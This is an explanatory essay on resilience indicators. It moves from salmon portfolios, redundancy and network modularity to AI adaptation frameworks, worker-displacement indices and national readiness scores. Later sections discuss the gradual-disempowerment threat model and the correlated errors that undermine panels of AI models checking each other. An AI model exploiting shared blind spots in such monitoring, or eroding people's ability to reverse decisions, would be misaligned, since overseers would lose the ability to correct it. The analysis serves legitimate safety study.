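The same thing happens among people. Walker, Crépin and colleagues, in *Response diversity as a sustainability strategy*, give the example of fishers who try to protect themselves from a bad catch by selling and repairing fishing gear. If the fish disappear, the gear business will lose its customers too. They call this "false response diversity", and an index that counted sources of income would not detect it.

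One way to measure response diversity is to ask how far gains offset losses. The divergence score used by Kunze, Petchey and colleagues (2025), in *Species Interactions Determine the Importance of Response Diversity for Community Stability*, works like this:

divergence = (range − difference in size between the two extremes) / range

Suppose a drought changes a region's harvests, with wheat falling by 30%, barley falling by 10% and sorghum rising by 10%. The range from the biggest loss to the biggest gain is 40 points. Ignoring their signs, those two changes differ by 20 points, so divergence is (40 − 20)/40, or 0.5. If all three harvests had fallen, divergence would be 0. A score of 1 would mean the biggest gain was as large as the biggest loss.

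### The salmon of Bristol Bay

The best-known evidence for diversity of this kind comes from Bristol Bay in Alaska, which has the world's largest run of sockeye salmon. The fish return to spawn where they were born, so the run consists of several hundred separate populations. A dry summer might strand fish in shallow streams but do little harm to those in deep lakes.

In *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species*, Schindler, Hilborn and colleagues (2010) used five decades of data on Bristol Bay salmon. They calculated that if the salmon had formed one uniform population, yearly returns would have varied 2.2 times as much and the fishery would have had to close ten times as often. The uniform population is hypothetical, since nobody can observe Bristol Bay without its diversity, but the calculation draws on an unusually long record.

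The benefit is large, but well below what 300 populations of equal size that varied independently would provide. Their total would be about 17 times as steady as a single population (the square root of 300). About five such populations would be enough to provide a factor of 2.2. The salmon get less protection because their populations differ greatly in size and partly rise and fall together.

Populations can also start to rise and fall together over time. Moore, McClure and colleagues (2010), in *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon*, found that more than 90% of the Chinook salmon populations they studied in the Snake River basin, in the north-western United States, became more synchronized over 40 years. The use of hatcheries grew over the same period. Bristol Bay's sockeye, which people had disturbed less, showed no such general trend. Counting the Snake River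 populations would not have revealed that they were losing their value as insurance.

More recently, Bristol Bay's sockeye run reached a record 62.3 million fish in 2018, compared with a long-term average of 35.1 million, according to *Biological and environmental covariates of juvenile sockeye salmon distribution and abundance*. But *Declines in body size of sockeye salmon associated with increased competition* reports that the average fish weighs about 10% less than in the 1960s, and that fish spending two years in fresh water and three at sea have almost vanished from recent returns. Having many nursery lakes does little to protect the populations from a problem they all share in the ocean. As with the lake trout of the 1930s, a large catch is a poor indicator of whether the fishery is losing some of its resilience.

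Diversity can be a disadvantage in the short run. Greene, Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Improved viability of populations with diverse life history portfolios*, found that in nine Bristol Bay populations, more varied life histories were associated with slower growth over one or two generations but faster growth over longer periods. A manager judged on next year's catch would therefore have little reason to protect this variety.

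The benefit can extend to people's incomes. *The portfolio effect in a small-scale fishery reduces catch and fishing income* describes an estuary where different fish thrive at different salt levels, so fishers who catch several species have steadier catches. Their incomes are steadier still, apparently because the prices of different fish also move separately.

### When diversity doesn't help

The salmon face conditions that favor some populations one year and others the next, whereas a sudden shock may hurt nearly everything. Kunze and colleagues tested whether response diversity was related to stability under such shocks, using data from 134 experiments that exposed communities of organisms to a temporary disturbance such as a drought, a flood or pollution. A community's stability was significantly related to the average response of its species, but not to either of two measures of response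 diversity.

That second result is partly arithmetic, since a community's total is the sum of its species. The first result is more informative. In the team's simulations, response diversity was associated with stability when species did not compete, but the relationship weakened as competition increased. Kunze and colleagues conclude that after a sudden shock, stability is highest when species uniformly resist it or recover quickly.

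If a town's only threat is one well-understood flood, putting every house on piers would be better than trying five designs. Diversity is more useful when nobody knows which shock will come. An index that rewards diversity regardless of the threat will therefore overrate diversity in some places.

A system may also keep its total steady in ways that harm some of its parts. *Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities* found that, with more response diversity, a grassland's output held steadier while its mix of species changed more. Such changes may matter more in a society than in a grassland. If a region's total employment holds up because new firms replace old ones, the people who worked for the old firms may still be out of work.

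### How much three checks are worth

Redundancy means having several parts that can do the same job. Suppose three inspectors each review the plans for a new flood wall, and each misses 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that all three use the same manual, which leaves out a type of weak soil, and that this omission causes a fifth of each inspector's misses. All three then miss the same 2% of errors. Other errors that all three happen to miss independently add about 0.05%, so the total is still about 2%, or 20 times as many as before. Engineers call this common-cause failure.

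The table shows how many errors out of 10,000 would get past every inspector.

| Inspectors | Independent misses | A fifth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 265 |
| 3 | 10 | 205 |
| 4 | 1 | 200 |

A fourth inspector trained on the same manual would catch only five more errors. Replacing one of the three with an equally error-prone inspector trained on a different manual would cut the number of missed errors from 205 to about 27. An assessor who counts inspectors would credit the agency for the fourth inspector but not for the replacement.

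To test whether checks are independent, an agency could plant 1,000 known errors in practice plans. About one error would get past all three inspectors if they were independent, compared with about 20 for the three who share a manual. Real records can also help if they show which checks failed each time an error got through.

Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook because each part may look well protected. Walker, Crépin and colleagues describe how individual banks diversified to reduce their own risk before the financial crisis of 2007–2008. But many used similar risk models, so the banking sector as a whole became less diverse. AI systems trained in similar ways might likewise share failures.

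### Measuring modularity

Another way to limit damage is to keep it from spreading. A network is modular if it consists of groups with many links inside them and few between them. The usual measure is *Q*:

Q = Σ [L_c/L − (d_c/2L)²]

- L is the number of links in the whole network.
- L_c is the number of links inside group c.
- d_c is the number of link ends attached to the members of group c. A link between two members counts twice, and a link to an outsider counts once.
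- Σ means adding up the result for every group.

The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the group. The squared term is roughly the share that would lie there if the same link ends were joined at random. *Q* is therefore above zero when groups have more internal links than chance would produce.

Suppose two valleys have three towns each. Every pair of towns within a valley shares a computer system, and one more shared system links a town in one valley to a town in the other. The network has 7 links, 3 of them inside each valley, and each valley's towns have 7 of the 14 link ends. Each valley contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, and the two contributions add up to a *Q* of about 0.36.

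| Links between the valleys | Q |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 9 (every town linked to every other) | −0.10 |

Comparing *Q* between networks can mislead because *Q* depends partly on the number of groups. Two equal groups with no links between them score 0.5 and ten such groups score 0.9, even though a failure can't spread between groups in either network. *Q* also depends on how the researcher divides the network into groups, so researchers usually have a computer search for the division that gives the highest *Q*.

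A high modularity score doesn't necessarily reflect good planning either. *Generic Emergence of Modularity in Spatial Networks* (Gilarranz, 2020) shows that networks of habitat patches become modular simply because the patches are unevenly spaced and organisms move between them. Towns along a coast could look modular for the same reason.

### A test with springtails

Theorists had argued since the 1970s that modules keep damage from spreading through a network, but they had little experimental evidence. Gilarranz and colleagues (2017) tested the idea in *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact*. They studied springtails, tiny soil animals, in patches the animals could move between freely. The researchers severely reduced the population of one patch and tracked the effect on the others.

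In highly modular networks, the damage stayed within the module where it began. *Networks on the workbench* (Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues, 2014), an early account of the experiment, separates the effect of modules from that of distance by comparing patches the same number of steps from the damage. Patches in the same module as the damage lost more animals than those in other modules.

The team also built a mathematical model of the system. In the model, more modular networks held fewer animals in total when there was no disturbance, but even a small local disturbance was enough for the protection from modularity to make up for this. In the 2014 account, a comparison of networks of the same size showed no such reduction, so how large it is remains uncertain, and it may differ in other systems.

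### What these properties cost

Redundancy costs money even in years when nobody needs it. Walker, Crépin and colleagues point out that, before COVID-19, many regions had cut their emergency stocks of medical supplies to save money.

Dividing a system into modules slows the spread of harm, but it also slows help from reaching damaged parts. Damaged coral reefs, for example, recover faster when larvae can reach them from healthy ones. *Disturbance type determines how connectivity shapes ecosystem resilience* reports an experiment with algae-eating hermit crabs at three levels of connectivity, in which the type of disturbance determined whether connections helped. Connections are useful if grazers from healthy areas can replace those lost elsewhere, but disease can travel by the same routes.

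A computer virus and a rescue crew would travel between the two valleys by different links. Ideally, few cables would join the valleys' computer systems, while many roads and phone numbers would connect their rescue crews. An assessor should calculate *Q* separately for each kind of link, because a single score for "connectedness" would combine links that can spread harm with links that can bring help.

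Diversity makes agreement harder. Biggs and colleagues cite the international climate talks, where differences in countries' interests and expected losses contributed to a stalemate. They think resilience is highest between too little diversity, which makes a system brittle, and too much, which makes it stagnate. But they admit that nobody knows exactly how resilience changes with diversity, so there is no good basis for an index that adds a point for each extra kind of organization.

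### From ecosystems to institutions

Sales-Pardo (2017), in a commentary on the springtail experiment, notes that modularity can apply to any network, including a power grid or an economy. The formula does work for any network, but the experiments have been on plants and animals, including springtails and seaweed, not institutions. In FMRead's *Modularity Buffers the Spread of Spatial Perturbations in Macroalgal Networks*, researchers cleared some patches of seaweed so that invasive algal turf could spread, then measured the turf every summer from 2019 to 2023. As the title indicates, modularity limited the spread.

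Institutions are harder to measure, partly because it is unclear what counts as a link. Two agencies might share a budget, exchange data or have directors who are friends, and counting each kind of link separately would give a different *Q*. People also change their links during a crisis, whereas the springtails could not build new passages. Agencies that have had no contact for years may call each other within an hour of a flood. Biggs and colleagues add that there is little data on how social networks change over time, and that researchers understand the effects of social and economic diversity less well than those of ecological diversity.

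Researchers have used fairly simple methods to try to measure these properties in institutions. Users of the Adaptive Capacity Wheel rate redundancy from −2 to +2 by judgement. Sayles compared partnerships in the Whidbey Basin with shuffled networks, which is closer to how ecologists work. Neither method has shown that institutions with better-scoring structures handle shocks better.

Walker, Crépin and colleagues think that numerical measures of response diversity are of limited use, and suggest asking what disruptions each sector might face and what responses it has. For example, an assessor of a flood warning system could list who could still warn people after each possible failure.

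| Channel | Power cut | Phone network down | Ministry forbids warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages from the ministry | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| National radio with a generator | Works | Works | Fails |
| Town sirens | Fails | Works | Works |
| Volunteers who knock on doors | Works | Works | Works |

This table is more useful than a diversity score of 4 because it shows that the volunteers are the only channel that survives all three failures, and that the town would have no such channel if they moved away. However, the table covers only the failures that someone thought to include.

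## How resilience indicators have been applied to AI

A list of who could still act after each kind of failure would be as useful for an AI-assisted cyberattack as for a flood. Since 2024, a few research groups have begun applying methods from climate and disaster research to AI. They have built frameworks for countries and companies, an index of workers, and several national readiness scores.

### Adapting to AI as well as restricting it

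Climate policy distinguishes between cutting emissions and adaptation, which reduces the harm from whatever climate change still happens. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) applies the same distinction to AI. Most efforts to manage advanced AI resemble emissions cuts, because they change what AI systems can do or who can use them. Bernardi and colleagues want more adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm without changing what AI is available.

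Their main reason is that restrictions become harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper. The computing needed to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A government can supervise a few large laboratories but not every small firm. People can also strip the safeguards from models they have downloaded, and restrictions often block good uses along with bad ones. For example, a model that refuses to discuss viruses can't help a medical student learn about them. Bernardi and colleagues accept that restrictions on the most capable models of the day may remain more feasible.

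They sort adaptations by when they take effect.

| Type | Against a phishing attack | Against AI systems that make high-stakes decisions badly |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or costlier | Hide staff names and contact details | Limit automation in some roles until the systems prove trustworthy |
| Defence keeps the use from causing harm | Train staff to spot fake emails | Require human oversight of the decisions |
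| Remedy limits the damage afterwards | Keep false documents among the real ones, so that a thief can't rely on them | Have a government agency remove the AI from its role |

Bernardi and colleagues offer these examples to aid brainstorming and don't claim they would work. The last is the most doubtful, since an agency can remove an AI system only if it still has the power to do so.

To adapt, a society has to repeatedly assess the risks, choose responses, and carry them out while measuring whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call this ability "resilience", though it is closer to what most resilience researchers call "adaptive capacity". The main difficulty is speed, because people took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood, and society may not have that long to detect harms from AI, agree on responses and implement them.

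The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, divides resilience measures into those that resist a shock, absorb it, help people recover from it, or adapt society so that the next one does less harm. For AI-assisted biological attacks, its examples are screening of synthetic DNA orders, contact tracing, vaccine stockpiles, and stronger international rules.

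The report calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested" and finds little concrete evidence that most of the measures work in an AI context. Its examples come from threats that did not involve AI. Its one international comparison of preparedness is a World Economic Forum survey about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The survey recorded only the opinions of 409 respondents in 57 countries, or about seven per country.

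Funding is small too. The UK AI Security Institute awarded grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of several causes it covers. According to the report, the general shortage exists because the benefits of resilience are spread across society, so no single company or agency has much reason to pay for it.

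### A framework for countries, tried on Australia

In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose a way to score a society, which neither of the previous works offers. They borrowed its three categories from disaster research and developed indicators for two risks that AI might worsen.

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerability** | Reliance on digital services; past attacks | Population health; hospital capacity; extremist groups |
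| **Coping capacity** | Incident response; number of security professionals; how widely people install security patches | Emergency plans; stockpiles; trained responders |
| **Adaptive capacity** | Security standards; training of future specialists; AI literacy | Screening of DNA orders; long-term planning |

The framework leaves out loss of control over AI because the definitions needed to include it were judged to be still underdeveloped. A civilization's ability to correct its course might matter more for this risk than for any other.

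AI developers could use such an assessment to decide how strict a model's safeguards should be in each country, and governments could use it to find gaps in their own preparations. Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data. They did not calculate a total score, and they had trouble interpreting the individual figures because they had not defined how much resilience would be enough or collected the same data for other countries.

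Australia's entries show why a baseline matters. On one index of health security, the country scored only 50% for its handling of research that could be misused, yet that was the second-highest score in the world. According to the same index, Australia did not require sellers to screen orders for synthetic DNA. In cybersecurity, the International Telecommunication Union placed Australia in its top tier, but only 15% of government entities met the required security practices in 2024. An assessor who relied on rankings would have thought the country well prepared, even though what people had done gave reason to worry.

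Some of the data are weak in other ways. Australia's 1.8 million developers on the code-sharing site GitHub stand in for its number of cybersecurity professionals, though most of them probably do other work. A perfect score for communicating risks to the public appears under both coping and adaptive capacity. One entry is a B− that the AI model Claude gave a national health plan when assessing it against a NATO standard.

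The trial still produced a sensible list of possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles, DNA screening and better security practices across government. A government could make these improvements without knowing its total score.

A more basic problem is that Gandhi and colleagues define adaptive capacity as policies and other interventions that aim to reduce or adjust to risks over the medium to long term, which leaves out how readily a country can adopt or change them. Suppose two countries both require DNA screening. One reviews the rule every year and can amend it within months, while the other passed it after a decade of argument and has no procedure for changing it. Both would get equal credit under the framework, and a third country that has no rule yet but could pass one quickly would get none.

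Policies are much easier to observe than a latent ability, and a country that has adopted many of them has at least shown that it can act. But an assessor who wants to measure learning would also record when and why officials last revised each policy. Gandhi and colleagues came close to this when they looked for evidence that the Australian government used databases of AI incidents, and found none. This may be one of their most useful findings, but they report it in the background to the trial, not among the indicators.

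### A version for companies

Companies, as well as governments, affect how well a society copes with AI. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) adapts the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, which are systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. Most of its indicators are based on recommendations that a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, had given high priority.

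Four of the 16 indicators concern vulnerability, such as how widely a company deploys its agents and how much it lets them do without approval. Four concern coping, such as whether someone can halt an agent and whether logs record what it did. The other eight concern adaptive capacity, such as whether the company publishes incidents and pays outsiders to find flaws.

Simons and colleagues tested the method on 21 public Microsoft documents. They searched for 306 keywords, read the matching passages, and kept 142 that fitted an indicator. The documents best covered indicators where resilience also helps to sell products, such as security tools and controls on an agent's identity. Coverage was weaker for commitments that could cost the company money or limit its freedom, such as a duty to shut down agents in an emergency or to compensate people an agent harms.

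Counting passages would have given much more favorable results. Risk thresholds had the most matches of any indicator, with 25. Yet a Microsoft model that reaches the critical level, which includes fully automating AI research, faces "further review and mitigations" rather than a ban on deployment. Error remediation had 15 matches, but Microsoft mostly used "remediation" to mean fixing security problems. Simons and colleagues suggest that future scorecards could use the percentage of recommended actions a company covers. Such a scorecard would have to separate firm commitments from mentions, or companies could raise their scores by writing longer documents.

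Public documents also can't show whether a company keeps its promises or what it does without announcing it, as Simons and colleagues acknowledge. They leave testing whether independent coders would agree to later work. That test seems needed, because they write that the documents contained no discussion of rapid intervention, but their accompanying table lists two examples of it, including an automatic check that stops risky actions.

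### Which workers could recover from losing a job

The most developed of these measures is narrower and covers how well workers could manage if they lost their jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) scored 356 occupations, which cover 95.9% of the US workforce, on four components supported by research on past job losses.

| Component | What the index uses | Evidence that Manning and Aguirre cite |
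|---|---|---|
| Savings | Median wealth that workers could spend quickly, minus unsecured debt | People with savings can search for longer, but severance worth two months' pay did not noticeably raise later wages |
| Transferable skills | Similarity to other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones | 10 percentage points more transferability went with earnings losses 1–4% smaller |
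| Local job market | Density of workers where people in the occupation live | In Sweden, displaced workers lost substantially more in sparsely populated areas |
| Age | Share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score | In the US, displaced workers aged 55–64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35–44 |

For each component, Manning and Aguirre measured how many standard deviations an occupation lies from the average. They then averaged the four results with equal weights and ranked the occupations. For example, an occupation 1.0 above average on savings, 0.2 above on skills, and 0.4 below on both job density and age would average 0.1, which the ranking converts into a percentile. Marketing managers score 100, while general secretaries and administrative assistants score 14, meaning their capacity is higher than that of only 14% of American workers.

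Manning and Aguirre compared these scores with an estimate of exposure to AI, based on the share of an occupation's tasks for which a model of GPT-4's class could double productivity. More exposed occupations tend to have higher adaptive capacity, with a correlation of 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce covered, have high exposure and a capacity score in the lowest quarter. Most of these are clerical and administrative workers, and their share of the local workforce is highest in college towns and state capitals.

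About 6.1 million highly exposed workers fall in the lowest quarter for adaptive capacity, fewer than the 9 million or so expected if exposure and capacity were unrelated. This is mildly reassuring about office work as a whole, but not about secretaries.

The count is uncertain. The abstract of another version of the study, also by Manning and Aguirre, gives 3.3 million workers, or 2.5%. The count also depends on how exposure is measured. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) presents an index, calibrated partly to how people use Claude, that places only 0.5% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers in highly exposed occupations, compared with 4.7% under its benchmark. Models have also improved greatly since GPT-4, so a measure based on it probably misses tasks that AI can now do. The finding that clerical workers are the most vulnerable group is more reliable than any exact number, because it held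 up when Manning and Aguirre built their index in other ways.

An occupation's average also hides differences among its workers, and, as with farmers and fishers, those who have the means to adapt may not want to. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review, discusses the index alongside a survey of 1,500 workers about which of their tasks they would like AI to take over.

### If many occupations shrink at once

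The evidence behind the worker index comes from people who lost jobs while most other employers were operating normally. Manning and Aguirre warn that it may not apply if AI reshapes the whole economy. For example, displaced clerks might move into child care, which has low exposure to AI, but if enough of them did, child care workers would face much more competition for jobs.

The formula for transferable skills shows the problem clearly. It is a weighted average of how similar an occupation is to every other:

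transferability = Σ [jobs × similarity × (1 + growth)] / Σ [jobs × (1 + growth)]

Suppose a clerk could move into only two occupations, bookkeeping and care work, each with a million jobs. The similarity to the clerk's current work is 0.9 for bookkeeping and 0.5 for care work.

| Projected change in jobs | Clerk's transferability |
|---|---|
| Neither occupation changes | 0.70 |
| Bookkeeping shrinks by 80% | 0.57 |
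| Both shrink by 80% | 0.70 |

The score falls when bookkeeping shrinks, as it should. But when both occupations shrink, it returns to 0.70, even though four-fifths of the jobs the clerk could move into have disappeared. The formula measures how well a worker's skills match the remaining jobs, but not whether there are enough of those jobs.

The other components would also lose some of their value. Savings that cover a six-month job search are little help if the search takes three years, and a crowded city offers fewer openings per person if thousands of its residents lose similar jobs in the same month. The final ranking would not reflect these losses, because a percentile only compares workers with one another.

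Manning and Aguirre's index is therefore better suited to a period when AI displaces workers in some occupations while most others are still hiring. For transformative AI, an assessor would also need to know how people would support themselves if there were too few jobs, which depends more on governments than on workers' characteristics.

### Readiness to adopt AI

Several organizations score countries on how ready they are to use AI. The International Monetary Fund's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* covers 174 countries as of 2023. It gives each a score from 0 to 1, the simple average of four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The indicators include broadband subscriptions, science graduates, tariffs and the reliability of the postal service.

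One indicator rates how well a country's legal framework adapts to digital business models. This seems close to adaptive capacity, but a government that quickly legalized each new product would presumably score well even if it never withdrew a harmful one. The rating, like several others in the index, comes from a survey of perceptions, and the IMF advises against using the index to rank countries.

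*Who Can Change Course?* (2026) scores the United States at 0.77, France at 0.70 and China at 0.64. It notes that the index does not directly measure leadership in invention or the capacity to learn collectively. China scores below France even though Chinese developers make some of the leading downloadable models.

Readiness to adopt AI can even count against a country on a measure of resilience. Widespread internet use raises a country's score on the IMF's index, but Gandhi and colleagues treat it as a sign of vulnerability because people who rely on digital services have more to lose from a cyberattack. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes, but anyone who used the IMF's index to measure resilience would score this indicator in the wrong direction.

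Another complication is that these indices may partly reflect wealth. The World Bank has noted that high-income countries dominate the top of the IMF's index. *Beyond headcount and human capital* (2026) cites research in which national AI readiness indices track wealth and the quality of government so closely that nobody should assume they add information beyond income. Category labels can also be misleading. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) gives 15% of its score to "adaptive capacity", but the index rates how prepared 31 jurisdictions are for the possibility that AI systems could be sentient.

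### What it would take to test them

Researchers have tested American disaster indices against thousands of local storms and floods. No published account of these AI measures reports a similar test of a whole index against later harm or recovery.

| Measure | A fair test | What researchers have done |
|---|---|---|
| Country framework | Countries with higher scores suffer less from comparable AI-assisted attacks | Tried it on one country, without a total score |
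| Company version | Companies that cover more indicators have fewer or milder incidents | Proposed this test but not run it |
| Worker index | Displaced workers in high-scoring occupations lose less income | Cited evidence for the separate components |
| IMF index | Countries with higher scores later adopt AI more smoothly | Checked that another way of combining the data gave equivalent results |

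*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) tests national estimates of AI exposure against data on AI use from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. It finds that countries with more exposed economies also use AI more. In the Microsoft data, an exposure score 0.10 higher was associated with about 203 more users per 1,000 working-age people. This is good evidence that the estimates measure something real, but a country could adopt AI quickly and still be slow to notice what was going wrong.

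Country-level tests will be difficult even when the data exist. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, compared an index of AI hiring with employment in 24 to 27 European countries. A higher index was associated with employment growth about half a percentage point lower. But two or three countries supplied most of the signal, so the effect would have had to be 1.8 to 4.5 times as large for the analysis to detect it reliably. The association also disappeared from the newer data when they excluded a 2021 break in the employment survey.

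The index is also flawed because it compares growth in AI hiring with growth in all hiring. It can rise because firms want more AI specialists or because they have stopped recruiting everyone else. The publisher does not release the separate figures that would show which. Anyone building a national resilience score could avoid this problem by publishing both counts.

The worker index would be the easiest to test because researchers would not have to wait for AI to displace anyone. They could calculate the scores from data collected before an earlier wave of layoffs and check whether, among the people who lost their jobs, those from low-scoring occupations lost more income over the next five years. They could then repeat the comparison for a deep recession, when many occupations shrank together, to see whether the scores still predicted who recovered.

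## Whether the indicators could show that a civilization can correct its mistakes

Researchers can test the worker index against past layoffs because people still lose and find jobs in much the same way. An assessor who uses an indicator from research on fisheries or flood-prone towns to judge a whole civilization has no such test, and first has to ask whether the indicator would still mean the same thing.

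### Five conditions for a transfer

Adger and colleagues kept literacy as an indicator because countries with higher literacy had fewer deaths in climate-related disasters. Literacy would be evidence that a civilization under transformative AI can correct its mistakes only if five conditions held.

- **The same construct.** Literacy would have to go with changing course, which is a different achievement from surviving a storm.
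- **A mechanism that still operates.** Literate people may be better at holding officials to account, but that helps only while officials have to listen to them.
- **Comparable cases.** The assessor needs several civilizations, or parts of one, that faced similar trouble.
- **Observable outcomes.** Someone has to be able to tell afterwards whether people corrected the mistake.
- **Enough time.** The score has to arrive while people can still act on it.

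*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Suppose two countries let AI run their power grids. One keeps engineers who practise running the grid by hand, and a law that lets parliament end the AI contract. The other has closed its control rooms. People have equally little to do with the daily running of either grid, but only the first country could easily reverse its decision. An assessor should therefore score the means of reversing a decision separately from people's present influence.

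### Reasons for and against borrowing

Some of these indicators are worth borrowing because they rest on logic more than on past disasters. This is a better reason than their main attraction, which is that general resilience is meant for shocks nobody has foreseen. If people need 12 years to respond and have 10, they will be too late, whether the problem is a fishery or an AI system. Checkers who share a blind spot will miss the same errors, whether they are engineers or computer programs. An agency that isn't allowed to question its goal can't correct that goal if it is wrong. The assessor still needs accurate inputs, but doesn't have to assume that civilization behaves like a town.

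Researchers use income, literacy and trust as indicators because they have been associated with better outcomes in the past, but that association may not hold if its causes change.

Researchers compared 66 communities after floods and thousands of American counties after storms, but there is only one civilization to study. They could compare countries instead for some purposes, but if most countries rely on the same few AI companies, they may all fail at the same time.

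A civilization also has no one outside it to help it recover. A flooded county can get federal aid, and a non-profit helped the villages in South India write their water rules. Scores that predict recovery in places with access to outside help may not predict it for a civilization.

There are also few recoveries to study. Humanity has corrected some global mistakes. For example, scientists warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed on a treaty to limit them. But those chemicals did not affect how the negotiators thought or where they got their information, whereas AI may draft the laws, write the news and compile the statistics used in the assessor's score. The floods and droughts studied in adaptive capacity research could not change the institutions under assessment in this way.

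### Wealth, schooling and state capacity when AI does the work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how such a change could make familiar indicators misleading. They argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed people. Governments need workers to tax and officials to carry out decisions, and companies need customers with wages to spend and staff, who can quit. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, people could lose this leverage even if no AI system tries to seize power and nobody abolishes elections.

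States that get most of their revenue from oil are a partial precedent. They depend less on taxing their citizens, so they have less reason to respond to them. Norway is an exception, but it was already a democracy when it found oil.

Suppose a country produces 100 units of output a year, of which workers earn 60. AI raises output to 400, while total wages fall to 20. If the population stays the same, income per person quadruples, though workers earn a third of what they did. With a 30% tax on all income, the government's revenue rises from 30 units to 120, but the part that comes from wages falls from 18 to 6. A national index would show a richer country with a better-funded state, but not that the share of the state's revenue that comes from wages has fallen from 60% to 5%.

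| Indicator | Why it may go with correctability today | What could happen when AI does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | People with money can afford to strike, move or fund a campaign | Output rises while most people earn less |
| Schooling | Skilled workers are hard to replace, so employers and governments listen to them | People stay well educated but have little leverage, or governments stop paying for schools |
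| Government effectiveness | Officials can carry out a change of course | AI carries out policies efficiently, including ones that most people oppose |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures of people's influence, including labour's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws, which could show whether people can still understand them. These measures are more relevant than income or schooling, but nobody has tested whether they predict a loss of control. Labour's share could also be low in a country whose people live well on shared profits and firmly control their government.

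### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the trend worse but none that slows it. People who lose work or status may organize, and political systems will adopt AI at different speeds. Jedlička expects serious conflict, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives, because people react to what they think is coming. Precedents include the Luddites, who broke power looms in England in 1811–1812, and recent strikes by writers who wanted rules on the use of AI.

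Jedlička's paper is right that a passive public is unlikely, but resistance also has to work. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios needed their scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of dependence. An assessor could record what people can still withhold, such as labour, taxes, votes or military service, and when withholding it last changed a decision.

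*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes two further objections. One is that people who own capital would keep their influence, so power would be concentrated among a few people rather than lost by everyone. That seems plausible, and it is a reason to report influence by group, since an average would hide the loss as the city's flood score hid Millside.

The other objection, that a slow risk gives people time to understand it and respond, assumes that people have the ability the assessor is trying to measure. People around Lake Mendota had half a century to respond to pollution they knew about.

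Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) is more optimistic, and expects AI to be fairly decentralized, with lasting checks and balances. It finds no good argument that enough AI systems would collude against people, since systems in China and America are unlikely to collude even with each other. But separate systems can fail together without colluding if they make the same mistakes.

### How many AI checkers are worth having

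An organization that uses AI to check AI might buy models from several companies, hoping that one will catch what another misses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem.

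Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *φ* (phi) is the average correlation between their errors. For nine models from seven families, *φ* was 0.39 on the main test, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even a thousand models would be equivalent to fewer than three. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent models would all have been wrong on less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

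For each question, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as an error if most of 100 human readers disagreed with it. The readers disagreed among themselves about many of the questions, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable interpretations.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing forecasts with what happened. Across 568 questions, the errors of models from three companies correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. By Kohli's formula, the three models would be worth about 1.2 independent votes. But some of the correlation has nothing to do with AI, because an event that surprises one sensible forecaster will usually surprise others.

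Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that much of the apparent correlation between models disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative, when they allowed for some questions being harder than others. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model shares a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. Shared errors can therefore be hardest to detect when all the models analysed make them. OpenAI's models, for example, seemed almost uncorrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, and the correlation appeared only after they added other companies' models.

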